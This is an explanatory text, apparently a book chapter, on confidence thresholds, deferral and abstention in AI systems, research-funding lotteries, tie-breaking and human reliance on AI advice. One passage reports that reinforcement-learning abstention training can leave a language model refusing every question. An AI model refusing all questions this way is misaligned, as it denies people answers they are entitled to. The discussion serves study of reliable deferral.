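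Doku admits that the condition more or less requires confidence to mean what it is supposed to mean. The practical value is in checking whether it holds. Small dips are harmless. If the five bands were right 55%, 75%, 70%, 90% and 95% of the time, accuracy on the remaining cases would still rise each time the lowest band was deferred. Chance can also distort the curve, since a measured accuracy of 90% on 100 cases has a standard deviation of 3 points. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates from fewer than 50 cases.

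Some accuracy targets are out of reach however good the confidence score is, because a threshold only selects which of a system's answers to act on and can't make wrong answers right. If the system is right on a share p of all cases and acts on a share c, its accuracy on the cases it acts on can't exceed p/c. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, recommend checking this limit first. They tested eight small language models on patients with extremely rare diseases, and the best model ranked the right disease first in 4.6% of cases. Even with perfect confidence scores, a hospital that acted on that model's answers for 10% of these patients couldn't get above 46% accuracy on that group.

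### How informative confidence is

The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures in one number how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates the groups perfectly, 0.5 means it ranks them no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. The steady system has an AUC of 0.71 and the overconfident one 0.59. The overconfident system scores above 0.5 even though its most confident answers are among its worst, so a designer needs to see the curve as well.

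A model's confidence can be a better guide to its errors on one set of questions than on another, even when it is equally accurate on both. *Jev-ToM* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on two sets of questions about what other people know and believe. Jev got about 40% wrong on both. Keeping only the most confident half of its answers reduced the error rate to 23% on one set but only 35% on the other.

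Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 language models 524 questions and asked whether they would keep each answer and bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and 98.7% of its most confident 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed flat as its confidence rose. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% overall to 11.3% on its most confident tenth. R1 kept only 18% of its answers, and a quarter of those were right, compared with 98.6% of the answers it withdrew, so withdrawing an answer was a strong sign that it was right. Results also varied by subject. Sonnet's AUC was 0.97 on one group of questions and 0.49, about chance, on another. A designer should therefore run the test on the kind of case the system will face.

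For systems that give raw scores instead of probabilities, the margin may be a better signal than the top score. For example, a long list of symptoms might raise the score of every disease, so that one patient's top two diseases score 90 and 88 while another's score 55 and 35. The first patient has the higher top score, but the second patient's leading diagnosis is further ahead of the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues tested Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes that could explain a patient's symptoms, and found that the margin was a better guide to accuracy than the top score, which was unreliable. Exomiser was right for 13.3% of patients with extremely rare diseases, and for 29.0% of the tenth of those patients with the largest margins.

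The margin is a poor guide to whether the right answer is on the list at all. Low scores for every option can be a sign that it isn't, and subtracting one score from another loses that information. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the scores alone can't show whether switching to the margin would help; finding out requires cases with known answers.

### Missing data and changed conditions

Doku's tests suggest that a confidence signal works when it measures the main source of uncertainty. In the film test, a system predicted people's ratings and based its confidence on the number of earlier ratings for the film, from the user or both. The table shows the typical error, in stars, when the system skips its least confident predictions.

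| Predictions skipped | New users | New films | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 |

With new users or new films, the problem is missing data, which the number of ratings reveals. Skipping the predictions with the fewest ratings behind them hardly ever raises the error, though the benefit is small for new films. In the last column, which covers ratings given after the period the system learned from, skipping these predictions helps at first, then makes the results worse. Someone who rated hundreds of films years ago has a long record, but their tastes may have changed.

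Resetting the thresholds on recent data didn't solve this. Across four successive blocks of ratings, the average error was 1.032 with resets and 1.028 without. The difference came from the first block, where there were no recent data to use. In the other three, the resets changed almost nothing. The ratings count didn't contain the information the system needed, so moving the threshold couldn't help. Disagreement among five versions of the system, trained from different random starting points, was a better signal. Skipping the 25% of predictions where they disagreed most reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

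In all three shopping and advertising datasets used for the e-commerce tests, shoppers in the high-confidence group bought more often than those in the medium group, for example 11.6% against 3.4% on one site. But for two of the datasets, "confidence" was the predicted chance of a purchase. These results show that likely buyers buy more, which helps a shop decide whom to show an offer, but not that confident predictions are right more often, since a confident prediction of no purchase would count as low confidence. The test did reveal that, with hand-picked weights, the low-confidence group in the advertising data bought more often than the medium group. A trained model fixed this.

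In the clinical test, a system assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93% |

The curve rises steadily, but a hospital that needed 86% accuracy would have to review 92% of the stays by hand. Because so few answers are right overall, even perfect confidence scores couldn't give 90% accuracy on more than 39% of the stays.

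Some designers instead train a second model to spot "exceptional" cases, where the first model is likely to make a large error. Doku tried this with the film ratings, labelling the 5% with the largest errors as exceptional. The second model's AUC was about 0.71 on its training data and 0.61 to 0.62 on new data. Changed conditions may not fully explain the drop. The rating system had already been fitted to the first set of ratings, so its errors there were smaller and perhaps different in kind.

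The evidence that confidence fails when conditions change comes mainly from this one set of film ratings, and none of the tests used a live system.

### Fast models that defer to a reasoning model

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) studied deferral in the video game Doom. Fast models chose each action from a list in a single step, and a slower reasoning model could take over. A rule-based program supplied the answers that counted as right. The reasoning model was right 69% of the time on its own. In the table, the reasoning model answers the 30% of questions where each fast model was least confident. The last column compares this with deferring a random 30%.

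| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUC | Accuracy with deferral | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, decision version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

Of the four fast models, the most accurate gained almost nothing from using its confidence to decide when to defer, while the least accurate became the best. Across nine fast models, each tested with two orderings of the options, the rank correlation between AUC and the gain over random deferral was 0.87.

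The 15-point gain is subject to the optimizer's curse. When Bailo chose the fast model and the deferral rate on half the games and measured the gain on the other half, it was 13 points. Part of that came from the order of the options, since the right one was first in 41% of the questions. Shuffling the options reduced the gain to 8 points. Combining the fast model with the reasoning model also didn't reliably beat asking the reasoning model every time, but it needs the reasoning model for only a fraction of the decisions.

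Base Laya's confidence mostly reflected the type of situation. The model was right on 98% of fights, where its confidence was high, and never right about when to leave, where its confidence was low. Within a single type of situation, confidence predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. A fixed rule that sent every exit decision to the reasoning model might have provided much of the same benefit.

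### Agreement with physicians in epilepsy care

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present a system that reads clinic notes for children with epilepsy in Uganda and predicts which drugs the physician prescribed. It learns by revising its own written instructions after mistakes. It measures its confidence by how much the prescriptions from five saved versions of those instructions agree.

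| Cases kept | Agreement, first group of patients | Agreement, second group of patients |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

The system's agreement on the half of cases where it was less confident must therefore have been about 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, so its confidence separated the cases well. The second group is the harder test because the system was trained only on patients in the first.

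Agreement with physicians doesn't show that patients benefit, because physicians prescribe what is in stock and what families can afford, and a system that copies them copies those limits too. If physicians chose the best available treatment 80% of the time, a system that agreed with them in 95% of cases could be choosing it anywhere from 75% to 85% of the time. Researchers would have to follow patients' seizures to find out whether they do better, and Rajesh and colleagues are now working on predicting those outcomes. They also chose their thresholds after seeing the results, and state that the system isn't ready to prescribe on its own.

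### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold may look good on held-out cases by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe a way to account for this in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*.

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, say 5%, and the acceptable risk of missing that target, say 5%.
2. Write down a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any results.
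3. For each threshold, count the held-out cases the system would act on and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of 5%, divided by the number of thresholds on the list.
5. Use the threshold with the greatest coverage whose bound is within the target. If there isn't one, the evidence doesn't support the target.

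Suppose the system acts on 200 cases and makes 4 errors, or 2%. If the designer considered only one threshold, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.5% and the threshold passes. If the designer considered ten, the bound is 6.2% and the threshold fails. Even with no errors, the designer needs 59 cases to support a single threshold and 104 to support one of ten.

Dividing the allowed risk by the number of thresholds tested guards against the optimizer's curse. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) skips this correction, so it claims no overall guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (2026) corrects for more than most papers do, counting every combination of method, threshold and sample size. Testing thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stopping at the first failure needs no such correction. But that search would end immediately if accuracy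 were poor in the highest confidence band, so *I-CALM* (2026) starts from several points in the order and divides the risk among them.

Dong and Shinnou's experiments used a version of the method that doesn't divide the risk or stop at the first failure, so their proof doesn't cover it. It still mostly worked. With a target error rate of 5% on a set of common-sense questions, OpenChat-3.5 answered 66% of them and got 4.3% of those wrong, compared with 18% when it answered every question. For a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, the method found a usable threshold in only 14 of 100 attempts, and the error rate in those averaged 5.5%, above the target.

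The guarantee holds on average over future cases like the held-out ones. It doesn't cover any particular group of patients, and it no longer holds if the cases change.

### Training language models to abstain

A designer can have a language model decline questions when its confidence falls below a threshold, or train the model to decline them. Training usually rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives a score in between for "I don't know". To compare the two approaches fairly, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the threshold until both answered the same share of questions (*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*).

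At equal coverage, a method can reduce errors by withholding more of the wrong answers or by getting more questions right. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong and answers 70 of them. If 25 of the 30 answers it withholds would have been wrong, 15 of its 70 answers are wrong (21%). If training also corrects 5 of those errors, the rate falls to 14%, even though the model is no better at selecting which answers to withhold.

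This is roughly what happened with TruthRL, a leading training method. About 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Withholding the untrained model's low-confidence answers worked just as well when confidence was measured by sampling several answers and checking how much their meanings differed. TruthRL's advantage was a net gain of about 5 right answers for every 100 questions answered.

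Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy, then added a threshold on confidence, which they estimated from the model's internal activity. At the same coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points lower than that of two other abstention methods. The lead over TruthRL came from one of the three models tested, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on average on the other two. All three were small models answering factual questions. A designer can also move the threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards usually changed its coverage by less than 5 points. Accuracy training can weaken a model's confidence signals, so the designer should refit the confidence estimate afterwards.

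Training can also make a model refuse everything. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of different attempts, so if every attempt is a refusal, they all earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) found that the usual pull back towards the original model also disappears at that point, so the model keeps refusing.

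A model can also stop partway through an answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (*Knowing When to Quit*, 2026) trained a small network to estimate, at each word, the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops when that chance falls below the value of the fallback, which amounts to applying Chow's rule throughout the answer. On olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When it finished only a tenth of its attempts, it was right on 64% of those it finished, compared with 34% for the alternatives.

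### Signs of failure in use

A drop in coverage is an early sign that the cases have changed, and a designer can see it without knowing any right answers. But coverage doesn't always drop when the cases change. In the film example, the number of ratings only grows, so confidence can rise while the predictions get worse. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the cases the system acts on. If the error rate is the intended 5%, a sample of 100 will contain ten or more errors less than 3% of the time, so finding ten is a good reason to stop and investigate.

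A threshold can also pass every accuracy test and still defer too many cases. On one of Doku's shopping sites, a simple rule based on the length of a visit separated buyers from non-buyers about as well as a trained model, but it put 30% of visits in its high-confidence group, compared with the model's 80%. When deferred cases go to a person, too many of them may also make that person less reliable. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that people's reliability changes with fatigue and bias, while most deferral methods treat it as fixed. Their method checks the expert's recent record before each deferral, and it outperformed earlier methods in tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech.

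The helper may also be no better than the system. One of Bailo's fast models, trained specifically for Doom, was right 86% of the time, and handing its least confident 30% of decisions to the reasoning model reduced that to 84%. To catch this, the designer needs to record what the system would have done in each deferred case and compare both answers with the outcome. The epilepsy data don't allow that comparison because the physician's prescription is the answer key, so the physician is always counted as right. The results therefore can't show whether a child whose case goes to a specialist will have fewer seizures.

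## Choosing among options that remain tied

Sometimes two options remain tied after someone has corrected the estimates and gathered all the information worth having. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed such cases in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). In their terms, people *choose* when they have a reason to prefer one option and *pick* when they are strictly indifferent, like a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans. Ullmann-Margalit also gives the example of a guest who may take only one candy from a bowl of seemingly identical ones. The guest has a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one, so they may as well take the nearest.

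People can also sensibly pick arbitrarily between options that differ. A contestant facing two closed doors, one of which hides a prize, has a lot at stake but no evidence about which door to choose. A traveller could spend an hour comparing two similar hotels, but the difference between them is probably too small to justify the hour.

### When a small improvement doesn't break the tie

One way to test whether two options are exactly equal is to improve one of them slightly. If a shop takes ten cents off one of two identical cans of soup, the shopper has a reason to buy that can. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, and the accounting salary then goes up by $500 a year. If they had seen the careers as exactly equal, the raise would settle the choice. Most people would still be undecided, so they can't have seen the careers as exactly equal. Philosophers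 call this the small-improvement argument.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, concludes that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. To show that they are comparable, Chang uses a chain of small steps. Someone may be unable to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the greater artist, but Mozart was clearly greater than some very bad painter. A series of imaginary painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from that bad painter to Michelangelo. If no single small step could make a painter impossible to compare with Mozart, then Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

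Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The ancient puzzle of the heap has the same form. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains does.

A simpler explanation is that the person doesn't know which career is better. Suppose they estimate that the two careers are equally good, the error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the raise is worth 1 point. The raise increases the chance that accounting is better from 50% to only 54%, which would explain why they still feel unsure.

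The two explanations lead to different advice. If the person is merely uncertain, they should take the accounting job with the raise, because it is now ahead by a point on average, or learn more about both jobs if that is worth the effort. If the careers are on a par, more facts may not help, and either choice is reasonable even after the raise.

Treating options as on a par is risky when choices come one after another. Someone could swap the accounting job with the raise for the skydiving job, then swap that for the accounting job without the raise. Each swap looks acceptable on its own, but the person ends up $500 a year worse off. They can avoid this by remembering what they have already turned down.

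### How a Swiss funder draws lots

A shopper can always break a tie by taking the nearest can, but a research funder that broke every tie in alphabetical order would disadvantage the same applicants every year. Some funders therefore break ties at random. A *partial lottery* selects at random only among candidates whose evaluations are close.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) tried drawing lots on fellowships for junior researchers from 2018 to 2020, then allowed it in all its funding schemes. Its 2021 announcement, *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, argues that when panels can't separate proposals on quality, unconscious biases about an applicant's background or field can decide the outcome, whereas a random draw doesn't depend on either.

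Reviewers disagree enough to make this a concern. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same proposals. The panels' agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also cites an estimate that reliably detecting small differences between average scores would take at least 100 reviewers per proposal.

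The method that Heyard and colleagues designed for the foundation works as follows.

1. Panel members score each proposal independently.
2. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, allowing for noise and for the fact that some panel members are stricter than others.
3. The model calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better. If B has a 30% chance of being better than A, and C has a 10% chance, A's expected rank is 1.4.
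4. The foundation sorts the proposals by expected rank and draws a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford.
5. For each proposal, the model gives a range that has a 50% probability of containing its true rank.
6. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is better than the line and rejects those whose whole range is worse. It draws lots for the remaining money among proposals whose ranges include the line.

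For the draw, someone puts each proposal's number in an opaque capsule and picks the capsules from a clear bowl on camera. The foundation then tells applicants whether chance decided their case.

Heyard and colleagues describe the 50% range as a political choice to keep the lotteries small. A 95% range would put many more proposals into the draw.

Drawing lots decides few cases. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), a consultants' report for the foundation, found that an average of 6% of submitted proposals entered a draw, ranging from 0 to 12% across schemes. Among proposals that panels discussed, 8.2% entered a draw, whereas ranking by simple average scores would have produced ties at the funding line for only 1.3%. Outside the draw, the two methods gave different outcomes for only about 0.3% of the discussed proposals, so the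 main effect of the new method is to decide borderline cases by chance.

Several panel members told CultureBase that it would be reasonable for 5 to 10% of proposals to go into the draw, but that the real figure could be 25 to 33%. They were wrong about the average, but individual panels varied widely. In one fellowship panel, 57% of proposals had average scores within half a point of the funding line, and 29% of the proposals discussed went into the draw. In a project-funding panel where only 12% of proposals were that close, 1% went into the draw.

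One panel member accepted lotteries near the funding line but complained that six or seven proposals could overlap even though the top half was much better than the bottom half. This is a fair criticism of the Swiss rule, which gives every proposal in the draw the same chance.

### Whether chance can improve the selection

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder with a full probability model never needs a lottery to get the best expected result.

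1. Once the reviews are in, the model gives an expected value for every possible selection of proposals.
2. The expected value of a lottery among those selections is a weighted average of their expected values.
3. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so making the best selection outright is at least as good as any lottery.

The Swiss method uses a full probability model, so uncertainty about quality isn't enough to justify its lotteries. A fair draw between two proposals does no harm if they are exactly tied, but it gives up half the margin on average if one is slightly ahead.

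That loss may still be worth accepting. The proof covers only the value of the proposals selected, but a lottery can also save panels hours of argument or reassure applicants that the decision was impartial. A funder can compare those benefits with half the margin.

Goldberg and colleagues argue that many funders have no trustworthy probability model. Models of reviewers' errors have worked poorly in practice, and funders seldom learn how good the rejected proposals would have been. These funders may know only a range for each proposal, such as its lowest and highest review scores.

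Suppose proposals A and B have overlapping ranges and there is money for only one. A funder that always picks A has no chance of funding the better proposal if B is better. Tossing a coin gives the funder a 50% chance whichever is better. A funder that wants to do as well as possible in the worst case should therefore toss the coin.

If the funder thought A had a 58% chance of being better, tossing a coin to get this protection would cut its chance of funding the better proposal by 8 percentage points. The protection also applies only before the toss. If the coin lands on B, the funder is then in the same position as one that picked B outright.

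Goldberg and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method called MERIT. It treats one proposal as better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's, and it allows for every ranking consistent with those comparisons. It then sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximise the expected number of truly best proposals selected under the least favourable ranking. A final adjustment prevents a proposal from winning while a clearly better one loses, which can happen at funders such as the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy because they draw lots among all proposals above a quality threshold.

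In simulations using the Swiss statistical model, MERIT, the Swiss lottery, and simply taking the model's top proposals all selected about the same number of the best proposals. Ranking by raw average scores did much worse because it ignored how strict each reviewer was, so correcting the scores mattered more than adding chance. MERIT was designed to do well in the worst case, and there it outperformed the other methods, selecting a share of top candidates up to 19 percentage points higher than the Swiss rule did.

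The value of the worst-case guarantee depends on the ranges. Some of these tests used 50% ranges, which exclude the true value half the time. If two proposals have equally precise estimates with independent errors, and their 50% ranges just fail to overlap, the lower one still has about a 17% chance of being better, which MERIT would treat as impossible. MERIT also ignores how much two ranges overlap, so it can give equal chances to proposals when one is probably better.

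Both MERIT and the Swiss rule can also reduce a proposal's chance of funding when more money becomes available. Suppose proposal 1 is clearly better than proposals 3 and 4, while proposal 2's range overlaps all the others. With one award, only proposals 1 and 2 could be the best, so each has a 50% chance. With two awards, proposal 1 is certain to be in the top two, so the other three compete for the other award and proposal 2's chance falls to 33%. In Swiss data from 2020, increasing the number of awards from 89 to 90 reduced some proposals' chances from 75% to 52% under the Swiss rule. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this and still give the best worst-case result.

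### When one reviewer's point matters too much

A tiny difference in scores can still have a large effect in a lottery meant to make such differences less important, because it can decide which options enter the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with two awards and eight proposals. One proposal is certain to win, and two others each have a 50% chance of getting the remaining award. If one reviewer gives a fourth proposal an extra point, it enters the draw. Its chance rises from zero to 33%, and the chances of the other two fall from 50% to 33%.

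They looked for the same problem in review scores from NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences, by simulating the selection of about 10% of accepted papers for talks. Under both MERIT and the Swiss rule, changing a single review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They searched for the most disruptive change, so a typical one-point change would have a smaller effect.

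Their solution, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes each candidate's chance rise steadily with its score:

chance = slope × score + constant, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1

The funder chooses the slope. A steeper slope brings the result closer to taking the top candidates, while a flatter one brings it closer to an equal lottery. The constant is whatever value makes the chances add up to the number of places.

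In their worked example, four candidates compete for two places and the slope is 2. The middle two score 0.4 and 0.7. The table gives the other two scores of 0.2 and 0.9, but any score of 0.3 or less would mean no chance of a place, and any score of 0.8 or more would guarantee one.

| Candidate | Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
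| Chloe | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dev | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 |

Dev takes one place, so Ben's and Chloe's chances of getting the other must add up to 1. Doubling their scores gives 0.8 and 1.4, which add up to 2.2. Subtracting 0.6 from each leaves Ben with a chance of 0.2 and Chloe with 0.8. The funder can then generate a random number between 0 and 1 and give the other place to Ben if it is below 0.2, and otherwise to Chloe.

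Choosing Dev and Chloe outright would give a total score of 1.6. The lottery averages 1.54, which is 0.06 lower, whereas an equal draw between Ben and Chloe would average 0.15 lower. But the lottery's result is less sensitive to small changes in the scores. If Ben's score rose to 0.5, the constant would become −0.7, and his chance would rise from 20% to 30% while Chloe's fell from 80% to 70%.

These losses are calculated as if the scores measured quality correctly. If the scores are noisy, the funder should shrink them before using the formula, because the lottery doesn't correct for noise. The method also can't always guarantee that a clearly better candidate beats a worse one. If the ranges are too narrow to overlap, that guarantee would require taking the top candidates outright, and a tiny change in score could again move someone from certain rejection to certain success.

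### Choosing among the runners-up

A funder with money for a few extra awards could draw lots among the rejected proposals, fund the next proposals in the ranking, or let individual reviewers rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel disliked. Some funders call the last option a golden ticket. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compared these approaches using 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024.

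Wang imagined extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year and checked how often other researchers cited the selected papers over two years. Papers with the highest average scores were 6.63 percentile points above papers chosen by lottery and 7.75 points above papers chosen for having one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, a method that did about as well as the lottery.

The lottery in this comparison drew from all the rejected papers, including very weak ones. The result shows that average scores contain useful information about rejected papers as a whole, but not that they can separate two nearly tied papers. Wang had no records of reviewers using real golden tickets and found citation records for only about 70% of the papers.

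Evidence from grants bears more directly on near-ties. Wang cites a study of 165 heart, lung and blood research projects that a US funder supported only because a stimulus package temporarily relaxed its funding line. Researchers found no clear difference in citations per dollar between these projects and 458 that had met the line. That doesn't prove the two groups were equally good, but it gives little reason to trust the panels' ranking near the line.

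### Letting a coin decide on a major life change

People can also feel torn between options that aren't equally good. For *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, such as quitting a job, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least two months. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt surveyed the participants after two months and again after six, and about 30% of them also named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done.

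People who got heads were about 25% more likely to report making a change than people who got tails. On important decisions, those who got heads were also happier on average six months later. On smaller questions too, people who got heads were more satisfied with their decision.

Comparing people who quit their jobs with people who stayed would be misleading, because the two groups differ in many ways. A coin toss avoids this problem by assigning the advice at random. Suppose 40% of people made a change after tails and 50% after heads, so the coin swayed one person in ten. If average happiness was 0.1 points higher after heads, the change must have raised the happiness of the people swayed by about 1 point on average. This assumes that the coin affects happiness only by affecting what people do, which would be wrong if, for example, people felt guilty about ignoring the advice to quit.

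Standard theory predicts that people who are exactly undecided will be equally happy on average whichever option they choose. Levitt's result suggests that they were too cautious, and that change was better than they thought. *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a publisher's press release, includes Levitt's advice to choose the change whenever you can't decide. If that is right, a coin toss is a poor way to decide, because half the time it will favor staying put.

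This advice warrants caution. Levitt recruited participants largely through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog and other media, and they had all chosen to visit a site that would toss a coin for them. Some may have already wanted to leave and been looking for encouragement. The number of completed surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six. If people who regretted a change were less likely to reply, the results would make change look better than it was. Levitt acknowledges these problems and thinks the coin's true effect on behaviour may be smaller than the estimate, but he sees less reason to suspect a strong bias in the happiness results.

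Not everyone who tossed the coin was evenly torn, either. The coin had about the same influence on people who had put their chance of making the change at 20%, 50% or 90%. The advice also doesn't help someone choosing between two new options, such as two houses, because neither is the status quo.

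## Why people over-rely and under-rely on automated advice

In Levitt's experiment, a coin toss changed what some people did, although it carried no information about which choice was better. Automated advice usually carries some information, and the recipient has to decide how much weight to give it. *Over-reliance* means following the advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. In a close call, giving the advice slightly too much or too little weight is enough to change the choice.

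### Measuring reliance

Many experiments now use a before-and-after method from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

1. The person answers a question without help, and the researchers record the answer.
2. The person sees the system's answer and gives a final one.
3. Among the cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the researchers count how often the person abandoned the right answer. This share measures over-reliance.
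4. Among the cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right, they count how often the person kept the wrong answer. This share measures under-reliance.

Suppose three doctors each read the same 100 scans, then see an automated system's readings. Each doctor reads 70 scans correctly at first, and the system reads 80 correctly. Each doctor and the system are both right on 60 scans. Only the system is right on 20, only the doctor is right on 10, and both give the same wrong answer on the other 10.

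| Doctor | Final answers matching the system | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers kept | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leah | 100% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Omar | 87% | 2 of 10 | 5 of 20 | 83% |
| Nina | 87% | 6 of 10 | 9 of 20 | 75% |

Leah always agrees with the system, so the hospital would do just as well without her. Omar and Nina agree with it equally often, but Omar does better than the system alone and Nina does worse. Their agreement rates don't show this difference, partly because 70 of the 100 cases were never in dispute.

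Omar and Nina each follow the system in 17 of the 30 disputed cases, so looking only at those cases doesn't solve the problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following a system too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. It reanalyses an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this did little harm. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so teaching people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. The ideal here assumes someone who can tell from the details of each question when the AI is right, but a less demanding version led to the same conclusions.

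Counting mistakes after the fact can also make a good policy look bad. Suppose that when a person and a system disagree, the system is right 52% of the time and the person 48%, and nothing indicates which is right in a given case. Always following the system is the best policy, but it gives the person an over-reliance rate of 100%, because they abandon every right answer they had. Never following it gives them an under-reliance rate of 100%, yet they are right only 4 percentage points less often. Guo and colleagues recommend measuring how much people lose by their choices, because a mistake about whom to trust matters little when both are about equally likely to be right.

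Researchers also define the terms differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten used an older definition, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing the advice. By that definition, Omar's over-reliance rate is 60% instead of 20%.

Watching what people do is a better way to measure their reliance on a system than asking them about it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. It is also necessary to measure both how often people reject right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations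 with examples were more likely to adopt right advice than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but they were also worse at resisting wrong advice.

### Earlier research on advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output without checking it properly. A 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners. An earlier experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy.

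Experiments with human advisers found that people tend to give advice too little weight. In a judge-advisor experiment, one person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise their own. According to a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, people typically move only about a third of the way towards the adviser's estimate, even when averaging the two would be more accurate.

For a numerical estimate, this discounting usually does little harm. If a person's own estimate and the adviser's have independent errors of 10, averaging them gives an error of 7.1, and moving a third of the way toward the adviser's gives 7.5. But when someone has to choose between two options, discounting can change the choice. Suppose a manager's own estimate puts B ahead by 3 points and an equally reliable adviser's puts A ahead by 5. The average puts A ahead by 1, but a manager who moves only a third of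 the way still has B slightly ahead and chooses it. Given the manager's estimate, discounting changes the choice only if the adviser puts A ahead by between 3 and 6 points, and choosing B then loses at most 1.5 points on average.

Later studies compared how people treat advice from algorithms and from humans. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible because people can trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes.

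In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of them did better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than current ones, so the size of the loss may be out of date. People now probably run a greater risk of overruling a system that is more accurate than they are.

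### Giving up "I don't know"

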